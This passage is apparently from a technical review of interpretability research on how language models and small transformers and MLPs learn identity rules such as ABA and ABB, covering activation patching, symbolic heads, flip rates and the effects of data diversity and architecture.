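1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare tokens within an example. At the second p, the query vector matches the key of the first p. What the head passes on is the earlier token's place in the example, not its features, so the second p now carries a mark for "same as the first token", which is role A. The second t receives the same mark.
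2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the final separator. They attend to the third token of each example, pick up the mark and predict that the next token will also fill role A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the predicted role back into a token. They match role A to the token that fills it in the query, and pass on that token's features. The answer is r.

After two ABB examples, the mark would be B and the retrieval heads would fetch s.

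The idea for the first stage came from the Abstractor, whose designers built in the same operation by hand. The last stage works only if r and s already have roles attached, even though neither has matched anything yet. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a tag to each token's vector, as earlier research found language models do when they link people or objects to their attributes.

### Swapping activity between prompts

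To find the heads, the researchers ran the model on two prompts, copied part of its activity from one run into the other, and measured how the prediction changed. This method is usually called activation patching or causal mediation analysis.

The two prompts have to use the same tokens in different roles. In both the ABA prompt "p q p, t u t, r s" and the ABB prompt "q p p, u t t, s r", the examples end in p and t and the answer is r, but these tokens fill role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If a head's activity encodes only the token it has found, copying that activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it encodes the role, the model should now complete the ABA prompt as if it were an ABB prompt and produce s, which was not the right answer to either prompt.

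A different pair isolates the retrieval heads. The rule stays the same and only the query tokens trade places:

| Prompt that supplies the activity | Its answer | Where the swap takes place | Heads that should shift the answer from r to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "q p p, u t t, s r" | r | third token of each example | symbol abstraction |
| "q p p, u t t, s r" | r | final separator | symbolic induction |
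| "p q p, t u t, s r" | s | final separator | retrieval |

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The measure of a swap's effect is

(*ℓ*′ₛ − *ℓ*′ᵣ) − (*ℓ*ₛ − *ℓ*ᵣ)

where *ℓ*ᵣ and *ℓ*ₛ are the logits of r and s before the swap, and *ℓ*′ᵣ and *ℓ*′ₛ are the logits after it. If r and s start at 12 and 9 and end at 10 and 11 (invented numbers), the result is 1 − (−3) = 4.

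A fairly small share of the heads had significant effects, and they were where the hypothesis predicted. Swaps at the third tokens had an effect in early layers. At the final separator, role had an effect in middle layers and token identity in later ones.

This is good evidence that the model uses information about the rule separately from information about the token. However, a positive score means only that the balance shifted towards s, not that s became the model's answer. The tests also cover only prompts that the model answers correctly. Yang and colleagues used 20 such prompts in the first version of the paper. The extended version used 200 and, according to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, kept only pairs in which the model gave both right answers a probability of at least 90%.

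### What the heads attend to and pass on

The attention patterns largely matched the predictions. The symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Their attention was more sharply focused in the second example than in the first, which may be one reason a single example is harder.

The researchers also compared each head's outputs across many prompts. If a head records roles, its outputs should be alike whenever the role is the same, whatever the token. If it records tokens, they should be alike whenever the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each of these ideal patterns:

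| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Fit to roles | Fit to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | third token of an example | the earlier token that matches it | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | final separator | third token of each example | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | final separator | the query token that is the answer | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The fit to roles is not entirely independent of the swaps, because a head passes the swap test only if its output differs between ABA and ABB. Any head chosen this way will therefore carry some information about the rule. Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads carry that information in the same form for every token. They trained a linear classifier to read the role from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction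 heads. So although the outputs keep some trace of the particular token, part of each output encodes the role in nearly the same way for all tokens.

In trials the model got wrong, the fit to roles was weaker but still substantial. It fell from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads. (These averages differ slightly from those in the table.) So the model seems to make many errors even though it partly encodes the role.

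Finally, the researchers switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest swap effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. When they instead switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or random heads, the probability fell as far only after nearly all of them were off. The model therefore needs the high-scoring heads for the task. This doesn't show that they are specialised for it, because switching off heads that the model needs for any kind of text would have the same effect.

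### Induction heads and function vectors

An ordinary induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. This is associative recall, the lookup that the one-example test is designed to block. Researchers identify these heads by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each token attends to the token that followed its previous occurrence.

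The correlation between this measure and the swap scores of symbolic induction heads was only 0.13 in the first version of the paper and 0.11 in the extended version. The two mechanisms therefore rely on largely separate heads, despite their similar names.

The overlap with function vectors was much greater. A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents a task. Researchers make one by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for a task such as giving a word's opposite. When they add the average to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples, the model still tends to give opposites. To find the heads that matter, they shuffle the answers in the examples so that the model performs badly, then measure how much putting back each head's normal output improves performance. This measure correlated with the symbolic induction scores at 0.82 in the first version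 and 0.86 in the extended one.

A correlation does not establish that a function vector can do the symbolic induction heads' job, but *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests this directly in the small model Gemma 2-2B. Given only "r s", the model answered r 1% of the time. Adding the function vector for ABA raised this to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy was still 65% when the symbolic induction heads were switched off, but only 13% when the retrieval heads were. For ABB, switching off the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can thus replace most of what the symbolic induction heads supply, but the model still needs retrieval heads to turn a role into a token. However, the vector worked this well only at 25 times its natural strength, and at natural strength accuracy on ABA was 2%.

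### With a single example

The same study measured accuracy after one example in three small models. It then copied activity from prompts with ten examples into the one-example prompts:

| | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA, one example | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| ABB, one example | 57.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% |
| ABA, with activity from all three kinds of head | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
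| ABA, symbolic induction heads only, same tokens | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| ABA, symbolic induction heads only, different tokens | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Averaged over the two rules, Gemma scored 37%, Qwen 41% and Llama 63%. Gemma and Qwen were below the 50% baseline, which a network can reach without using the example. Gemma improved with more examples, reaching 93% with four and 99% with ten.

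The heads that mattered most with ten examples were mostly the same ones that mattered with one, especially in Gemma and Llama, but their effect grew. The swap score of Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head rose from 1.4 to 9.0. Because logits are logarithmic, the swap changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 4 with one example and about 8,000 with ten. These scores come only from pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, so they don't cover the many one-example prompts that Gemma got wrong.

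The tests that copied activity are better evidence on that point, because they included the failures. Part of the improvement may be trivial, since the two prompts shared tokens and the retrieval heads could have carried the answer across. In Gemma, those heads alone raised accuracy on ABA to 67%. But this can't explain the result for the symbolic induction heads in the last row of the table, where accuracy rose in all three models even though the prompts had no tokens in common. In Llama, different tokens worked as well as the same ones, while they gave only about two-thirds of the improvement in Gemma and about half in Qwen. So these heads carry a rule that applies to new tokens, but in Gemma and Qwen they also carry something specific to the old ones.

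The results suggest that a small model can fail a one-example test even though it has most of the mechanisms needed to pass. One example seems to provide too weak a signal to activate them.

### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the swaps in 12 more models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

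Training data is a more likely cause of the difference than model size or design, but the 13 models differ in too many ways to be sure. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest Gemma-2 has about 2 billion, so size alone probably does not explain the difference. The GPT-2 design does not rule out such heads either. When Li and Webb trained networks of that design from scratch on one-example prompts, the networks developed symbol abstraction heads, though not the other two kinds.

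The attention patterns, similarity measures and removals all come from Llama-3.1 70B and the ABA and ABB patterns. For two harder tasks, Yang and colleagues repeated only the swaps in that model. One was letter-string analogies, and the other was verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. They found the same order of stages in both, but the individual heads overlapped only partly:

| Comparison of swap scores | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
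|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Identity rules and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Identity rules and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |

If the model used a single general-purpose mechanism for handling variables, the correlations should all be high. Some are low or negative, which suggests that the model uses several partly separate circuits that work in the same general way.

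In the letter strings, the model also has to change the retrieved letter into the next or previous one. The swaps indicated that this happens in the feedforward layers, mostly after retrieval. If those layers use a letter order learned during training, the model would have trouble with an altered alphabet even when it had found the right role. That would fit the results of Lewis and Mitchell and of Stevenson and colleagues, although nobody appears to have tested this explanation in the models used in those studies.

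Vision transformers may divide the work in a similar way. The ones Lepori and colleagues studied first encoded the objects and then compared them. However, that study did not look for these three kinds of head, so it does not replicate the language-model finding.

### Roles or places?

In ABA and ABB, the first place always has role A and the second always has role B, so a mark that means "role A" is hard to tell apart from one that means "copy the first place".

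Four-place patterns such as AABA can test part of this. An exact symbolic version of an ordinary induction head would look for an earlier occurrence of the preceding role and predict the role that followed it. That rule is ambiguous in AABA, where the first A is followed by A and the second by B. Yang and colleagues found that the query and key vectors of symbolic induction heads fitted a token's place in the example (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) better than they fitted the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29).

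The procedure is therefore closer to finding the same position in the earlier examples, identifying the role there, and copying that role's filler from the query. It works for any filler, as an identity rule requires. But it may depend on all the examples having the same layout, as they did in these tests. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation", and leaves open whether the findings extend to richer reasoning.

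### Whether the heads amount to symbols

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because its representation of a role stays the same whatever fills the role, and because the role works as a pointer to a filler stored elsewhere. On this definition, it matters little if "role A" is really "first place", since a pointer can point to a place. The evidence for the pointer is fairly strong. The retrieval heads' query vectors fitted roles much better than tokens (0.57 against 0.06), and what these heads fetched fitted tokens much better than roles (0.55 against 0.07).

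The other property holds only approximately, because traces of the token remain. The first version of the paper concluded that the model probably implements an approximate form of the three stages. The extended version leaves open whether the model carries out symbolic processes or only approximates them.

How closely a network must follow an algorithm to count as implementing it is an old philosophical problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes a standard based on interventions. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm, *τ* a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's, and *ω* a translation of the interventions. The network implements the algorithm if

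*τ*(Run(*Lᵢ*)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that the translation covers. In this case, changing the network's activity from "role A" to "role B" must have the same result as changing A to B in the three-stage algorithm and running it. Swaps between prompts are interventions of exactly this kind. Llama's results point in the right direction, but a shift in logits is weaker than the equality that the formula demands. The choice of translation matters too, because a loose enough translation would let almost any system count as implementing almost any algorithm.

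Yang and colleagues see Llama's success as evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbol processing, and as support for the older claim that abstract reasoning requires symbol processing of some kind. The criticism in the 1999 infant study applied only to networks without explicit variables. If Llama has learnt something like variables, its success does not contradict that criticism, but it shows that designers need not build variables in.

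The double conclusion has two problems. First, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, transformers start with some helpful features, such as attention's comparison of positions and its separation of queries and keys from values. "Built in" is therefore a matter of degree. Second, finding these heads in every model that did well does not prove that a network needs them to succeed.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem a mind has to solve from the process it uses to solve it, which people in this dispute often conflate. They argue that symbolic systems remain useful for describing the problem, partly because the networks that succeed were trained on language, code and mathematics, which are symbolic. But they think human behaviour is no longer good evidence for a symbolic process, because neural networks now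 behave similarly.

That argument is weaker if the networks succeed by developing their own symbol processing, because they would then not be examples of the behaviour without such processing. Griffiths and colleagues, including Taylor Webb, who also worked on the Llama study, allow that a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems could restore the case for symbols. They expect the truth to lie between networks simply implementing traditional symbolic systems and networks being so different that theories of the mind should drop symbols.

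The argument against calling the heads symbols is that they carry traces of token identity, differ from one relation to another and rely on a fixed layout. Griffiths and colleagues add that circuits in language models are often brittle. For example, a circuit that identifies who received a drink in a sentence about John and Mary fails after small changes in syntax. A computer program that used variables would have none of these weaknesses.

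A definition strict enough to exclude Llama's heads might exclude human reasoning too. In psychological experiments, how well people reason depends on what the problem is about as well as on its logical form, and language models show similar effects.

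## One example and one query: transformers and feedforward networks trained from scratch

Llama's success with ABA and ABB could come from the transformer design, from its huge and varied training text, or from both. Li and Webb tried to separate these explanations by training networks from random weights on only one-example prompts. They varied the data while keeping the architecture fixed, then did the reverse, and concluded that data diversity matters and architecture does not. Their evidence about data is good, but they compared architectures only on very short prompts and with plentiful training data.

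Each prompt has five tokens and no separator, as in "p q p r s" or "p q q r s", and the network predicts the sixth. The standard network is a transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (12 layers of 12 attention heads). It has between 86 and 94 million weights, depending on the vocabulary. Most training sets have two or five million different prompts. Al-Saeedi and Harma had already shown in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* that a transformer with only two layers can learn an abstract template and complete it.

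### How the transformer solves the task

The transformer first infers the rule from the example, using three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer. Like the heads Yang and colleagues found in Llama, these heads mark the third token as A or B. Li and Webb identified them by the same kind of activity swap, between pairs of examples that end in the same token, such as "p q q" and "q p q".

The network then has to apply the rule to the query. Llama has two further kinds of head for this, but the small transformer developed neither. Instead, it collects r and s at the final position and keeps them in separate directions, one for role A and one for role B. A rotation then brings one of them into line with the output. In a simplified version with two dimensions, r lies along the first axis, s lies along the second, and the output layer uses only the second:

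ABB: (*r*, *s*) → (*r*, *s*), so the answer is s

ABA: (*r*, *s*) → (−*s*, *r*), so the answer is r

The ABB example leaves the axes where they are, and the ABA example turns them by 90 degrees.

To follow this change across layers, Li and Webb used queries made of the same two tokens in either order. They trained a simple classifier on ABA prompts to predict whether a particular token was the right answer, then tested it on ABB prompts, and also did the reverse. Because the right answer fills a different role under each rule, a classifier that relies on roles will always be wrong under the other rule, while one that relies on the answer itself will always be right. Accuracy under the other rule was 0% in the first five layers, 29% in the sixth, 73% in the seventh and 100% in the last five.

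This is good evidence that the final position represents roles first and the answer later. The evidence that a rotation connects the two is weaker. The activity follows an arc from one arrangement to the other, but Li and Webb did not interfere with the rotation to see whether the answer changed.

### The flip rate

To compare networks, Li and Webb needed a single measure of how far each one represents the rule independently of the tokens. They recorded the activity at the third token in every layer and averaged it over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gives a vector *e*_A for each layer. The average over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens gives *e*_B. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity *z* at the third token to

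*z*′ = *z* − *e*_A + *e*_B

in all layers at once. On an ABB prompt, they subtracted *e*_B and added *e*_A. The prompt itself stayed the same.

The flip rate is the share of about 400 test prompts on which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer. For "p q p r s", that answer is s instead of r. The vectors are averages over other prompts, so they contain almost no information about r or s. A flip rate of 100% therefore means that one signal reverses the rule regardless of the tokens. This is a stricter test than the swaps in Llama, which measured only a shift in the scores.

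Low flip rates are harder to interpret because the network may be unable to do the task, may represent the rule differently for each token, or may represent it at another position.

### What happened as the data became more varied

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, with 10,000 tokens | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
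| Vocabulary, with two rules | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens with a fixed role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The result for 200 prompts is the least informative. Those prompts contain at most 800 different tokens, or 8% of the vocabulary, so almost every test prompt included tokens that never appeared in training. The network fitted its training prompts but failed on new ones. Because it could not complete either pattern, it could not flip from one to the other, so the flip rate adds little information beyond the low accuracy.

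The vocabulary results are more interesting because every network had reached 95% accuracy on new prompts when Li and Webb measured its flip rate. The rate was 0% with 50 tokens and 5% with 100. These networks had not simply memorised whole prompts, since a lookup table of the two million training prompts would score only about 59% with 50 tokens.

Li and Webb attribute this early success to first-order statistics, meaning facts about individual tokens, such as which role each one usually fills. But in this experiment any token could fill any role, so no single token predicted the rule. The network had to combine at least two tokens of the example. One way to do so without a general comparison is to memorise the three-token examples instead of the whole prompts. With *V* tokens there are only 2*V*(*V* − 1) of them, and a network that has stored the rule for each can apply it to any query:

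| Tokens | Possible examples | Average appearances of each in two million prompts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

The flip rate jumps at the point where this kind of memorisation becomes impractical. If the network looks up the example at the final position, swapping at the third token will reverse nothing. Li and Webb did not test this explanation.

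It would also account for much of the difference between two rules and ten. The two rules are the three-place patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten are five-place patterns such as ABABA and ABCBA. With 100 tokens, the ten rules allow about three million complete examples, roughly 150 times as many as the two rules do. Going from two rules to ten therefore also increases the pattern length and the number of possible examples, and any of these changes could have raised the flip rate.

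Other research supports the general claim about data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that transformers moved from memorising to generalising as the training tasks became more diverse, whether they were predicting draws from urns or fitting linear functions. But there are different kinds of diversity, and they don't always help. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial analogies between entities. The transformer never learnt to reason by analogy when the data had too few relations, which agrees with the result for ten rules. But more entities made the analogies harder to learn, whereas a larger vocabulary had helped Li and Webb's networks develop a general rule signal.

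### A shortcut that fails when roles reverse

The last row of the results concerns role-token bias, the share of tokens that fill only one role during training. At 100% bias, half of the tokens always fill role A and the other half role B, which permits the shortcut of reading the rule from the type of the third token and then picking a query token by position. Suppose that p and r are A-type tokens, and q and s are B-type:

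| Prompt | True rule | Type of third token | Rule the shortcut gives | Shortcut's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: p q p r s | ABA | A | ABA | r | r |
| Training: p q q r s | ABB | B | ABB | s | s |
| Reversed: q p q s r | ABA | B | ABB | r | s |
| Reversed: q p p s r | ABB | A | ABA | s | r |

The shortcut gives the right answer on every training prompt but the wrong answer on every reversed prompt. With a vocabulary of 100 and 100% bias, Li and Webb's transformers did the task almost perfectly with the usual roles and failed when the roles were reversed. With much larger vocabularies, they succeeded on reversed prompts at every level of bias. The shortcut was still available, but it requires the network to learn the type of each token separately, so a larger vocabulary means more to learn, whereas a comparison, once learnt, works for all tokens.

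Role reversal doesn't rule out every shortcut. A network could identify the type of the third token and choose the query token of the same type. On "q p q s r", the third token and s are both B-type, so this network would be right without comparing the tokens in the example. But it would still have to learn the type of every token, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain the success with large vocabularies.

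Li and Webb measured the flip rates for biased data on reversed prompts, and they describe the measure in two ways. Under the stricter description, the network's answer has to switch to that of the opposite rule. Under the looser one, it only has to match that answer after the swap. A network with the positional shortcut already gives the opposite rule's answer on every reversed prompt, so it would score 0% under the stricter description and could score 100% under the looser one. The reported figure of near 0% fits the stricter description and suggests that the swap did not change the answer, which the poor accuracy on reversed prompts had already largely implied.

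### The late switch

The early solution in the networks with small vocabularies was eventually replaced. When Li and Webb kept training these networks well past the point where accuracy levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

Li and Webb compare this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later. The resemblance is partial, because these networks already did well on new prompts before the switch. The late change was in how they represented the rule.

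The cause of the delay is uncertain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), small transformers that learnt modular addition generalised late only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared with enough data. Li and Webb used no weight decay, but they did use dropout, a form of regularisation that switched off a random tenth of the signals at each step. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler model in which weight decay affects how long the delay lasts but not whether grokking happens. A late improvement can also be temporary. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that generalised and then lost the ability on the same data after very long training without weight decay.

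Network size also mattered. Li and Webb trained a transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and 0.53 million weights on the 50-token task. It took longer than the 12-layer network to reach 95% accuracy, but its flip rate at that point was already 96%, compared with 0% for the larger network. Their explanation is that a small network lacks the capacity for the early solution and has to learn the general one from the start.

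A network can also keep an early solution as part of a later one. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs, with lines such as "k = 2" and "j = k", to give the value of one variable. Accuracy stayed at about 12% for 800 steps, then jumped to 56% when the network began to favour numbers from the first two lines. Much later it passed 99.9%, once the network could follow a chain of assignments wherever the chain began. When the answer was on the first line, though, the network still mostly used the earlier shortcut. The general mechanism had built on that shortcut and overrode it only where necessary. It is unknown whether the ABA and ABB networks also keep their earlier solution, because a high flip rate shows only that the general signal controls the answer.

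Long training can even favour memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, small transformers first labelled an image by finding its class in the context. After millions more sequences, they relied on the label stored in their weights and used the context only to narrow the choice to two labels. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, a test much like role reversal, the networks followed the swapped labels early in training but gave the original ones by the end. Memory was reliable because each class had kept the same label throughout training. It has no such advantage when fillers change roles freely, as in the 50-token task.

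### Removing parts of the transformer

For the comparison of architectures, Li and Webb used 10,000 tokens, five million prompts and no role-token bias. They changed one feature of the transformer at a time, choosing features that might help it handle symbols, and finally removed attention altogether:

| Network | What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | nothing | 100% |
| Separate weights by position | each position has its own feedforward weights | 100% |
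| Shared queries, keys and values | one table of weights produces all three | 100% |
| MLP attention | a small network scores each pair of positions, in place of a dot product | about 90%, with more variation between runs |
| MLP | no attention | 100% in all five runs |

The MLP represents each token as 64 numbers and joins the numbers from all positions into one list of 1,024, most of which is padding. Four blocks of fully connected layers process the list. The MLP has about 17 million weights, less than a fifth as many as the transformer.

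The transformer reached its maximum accuracy after roughly 20,000 steps and the MLP after roughly 40,000. At 24 prompts per step, that is about 480,000 and 960,000 prompts, both less than a fifth of the training set. Li and Webb describe the difference as a modest efficiency advantage for the transformer. But by a rough count, the MLP needed less than a tenth of the computation, because the transformer applies some 85 million weights at each of five positions, while the MLP applies its 17 million once per prompt.

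The MLP also responded to the data much as the transformer did. Its flip rate fell as role-token bias rose. On reversed prompts, it performed badly with 100 tokens and high bias, but perfectly with 10,000 tokens at any level of bias. Tong and Pehlevan had found a similar pattern in tasks where networks could either memorise or learn from context. As the number of regression functions or clusters of points in training grew, both MLPs and transformers switched from memorising to learning from context, though the MLPs needed somewhat more diversity to do so.

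The two 100% flip rates come from slightly different interventions. In the transformer, the swap changes only the third token's activity, and the rest of the network must use that change. The MLP has no separate activity for each position, so Li and Webb added the vector to its entire hidden state in every block. The MLP result still shows that one rule signal works for all tokens, since an average over other prompts cannot specify that the answer is now s. Li and Webb leave open where the MLP makes the comparison and how it selects the token.

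### Binding entities to attributes

A second task tested whether the findings extend beyond identity rules. Each input consists of two pairs and a query. For example, the right answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The actual prompts, again five million of them, used arbitrary tokens with new pairings each time.

The idea came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models add a similar vector, called a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. In a 30-billion-weight LLaMA model, they exchanged the average ID vectors of two people's countries, and accuracy fell from about 99% to 3% or less. When they also exchanged the people's vectors, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Li and Webb report no such control for their swaps, but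 a random vector would be very unlikely to produce the specific wrong answer that counts as a flip, let alone on every prompt.

They made the swap at the query token, replacing the average signal for "first pair" with the one for "second pair". They calculated the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The flip rate was 100% for the transformer and also for an MLP with eight blocks. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger ones. It fell to 44% when each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute during training.

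That last fall may have a different cause from the one in the ABA and ABB task. The bias offers no obvious shortcut here, because knowing that "Bob" is always an entity doesn't help identify which attribute is his. But a token that is always an entity is never a correct answer in training, so if the test reverses the roles, as it did in the main task, every correct answer is a token the network has learnt not to produce. Earlier transformer experiments with unseen symbols failed for much the same reason.

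The binding task is also more similar to the main one than it looks. The network compares the fifth token with the first and copies either the second or the fourth, so it again needs one comparison and one choice between fixed places. With only two pairs, position is enough to tell them apart, so the task avoids a difficulty that arises in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine language models with 2 to 72 billion weights and found that position becomes an unreliable guide in the middle of such lists, where the models also rely on two other mechanisms.

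### Does architecture really not matter?

Li and Webb measured the effects of data and architecture at different points in training. They compared vocabulary sizes and numbers of rules by the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy, but compared architectures by the flip rate at the end. The timing matters because of the late switch. Networks with 50 and 100 tokens also developed a strong rule signal eventually, so vocabulary size would have had a much smaller effect at the end of training. Network size had a very large effect at 95% accuracy, when the 2-layer and 12-layer transformers had flip rates of 96% and 0% on the same data. The results therefore show that data diversity strongly affects how soon the signal appears, and so does at least one feature of the network, its size.

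All the modified architectures also had 10,000 tokens and five million prompts, conditions under which the standard transformer already scored 100%. A feature that helps only when data are scarce would make no difference there.

None of the changes removed the shared token embeddings, either. Even the MLP represents q by the same 64 numbers in every position before adding positional information. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that an MLP without shared embeddings cannot apply a relation to unseen symbols. Li and Webb drew their test tokens from the trained vocabulary, so the proof does not apply to their results, which also do not show how any of these networks would handle unseen symbols.

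The short, fixed format is probably the biggest restriction. When the relevant items can be anywhere in a long input, architecture makes a large difference even with identical data. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on about 100,000 prompts, each with 32 pairs of tokens and one query. This is the binding task with 16 times as many pairs. They tuned the learning rate for every architecture and measured the average probability each gave to the right answer. At the largest size, this probability was 100% for attention, 90% for Mamba, 30% for Hyena and 1% for H3, another state-space model.

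They also found that networks that score well can use different mechanisms. Attention first stored each key with its value and looked it up later, while Mamba connected them within a single layer using a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens. Equal flip rates in a transformer and an MLP are similarly weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report that a transformer far outperformed an MLP. Each prompt revealed a new one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, one pair at a time, and the network had to predict the next output. Since no output could occur twice, the ideal network would rule out those already used. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.007 bits on average, and the MLP's by 1.85 bits. But the paper describes the MLP in one place as receiving the entire context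 and in another as processing each position independently. An MLP without access to the other positions would have failed whatever its training, so this result deserves little weight. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs failed at in-context regression beyond 26 examples, which is better evidence that MLPs handle long inputs poorly.

The small transformers never developed symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, so the findings also cover only part of the mechanism that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. Li and Webb suggest that these heads may require a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule holds. Until somebody trains networks that develop all three kinds of head, it remains open whether data diversity produces the full mechanism and whether an MLP could learn an equivalent.

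*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* offers some evidence about learning language from limited data. It trained models on only 10 million words, far fewer than an ordinary language model receives. Models with some relational attention heads did better on grammar tests than matched transformers with only ordinary attention, especially on subject-verb agreement and on limits to how far a question word can move. Increasing the share of relational heads brought no further benefit. Both designs are transformers, and neither was tested on learning from one example. But both were trained on the same text, and architecture had a larger effect on grammar than the change in training objective that the study also tried.
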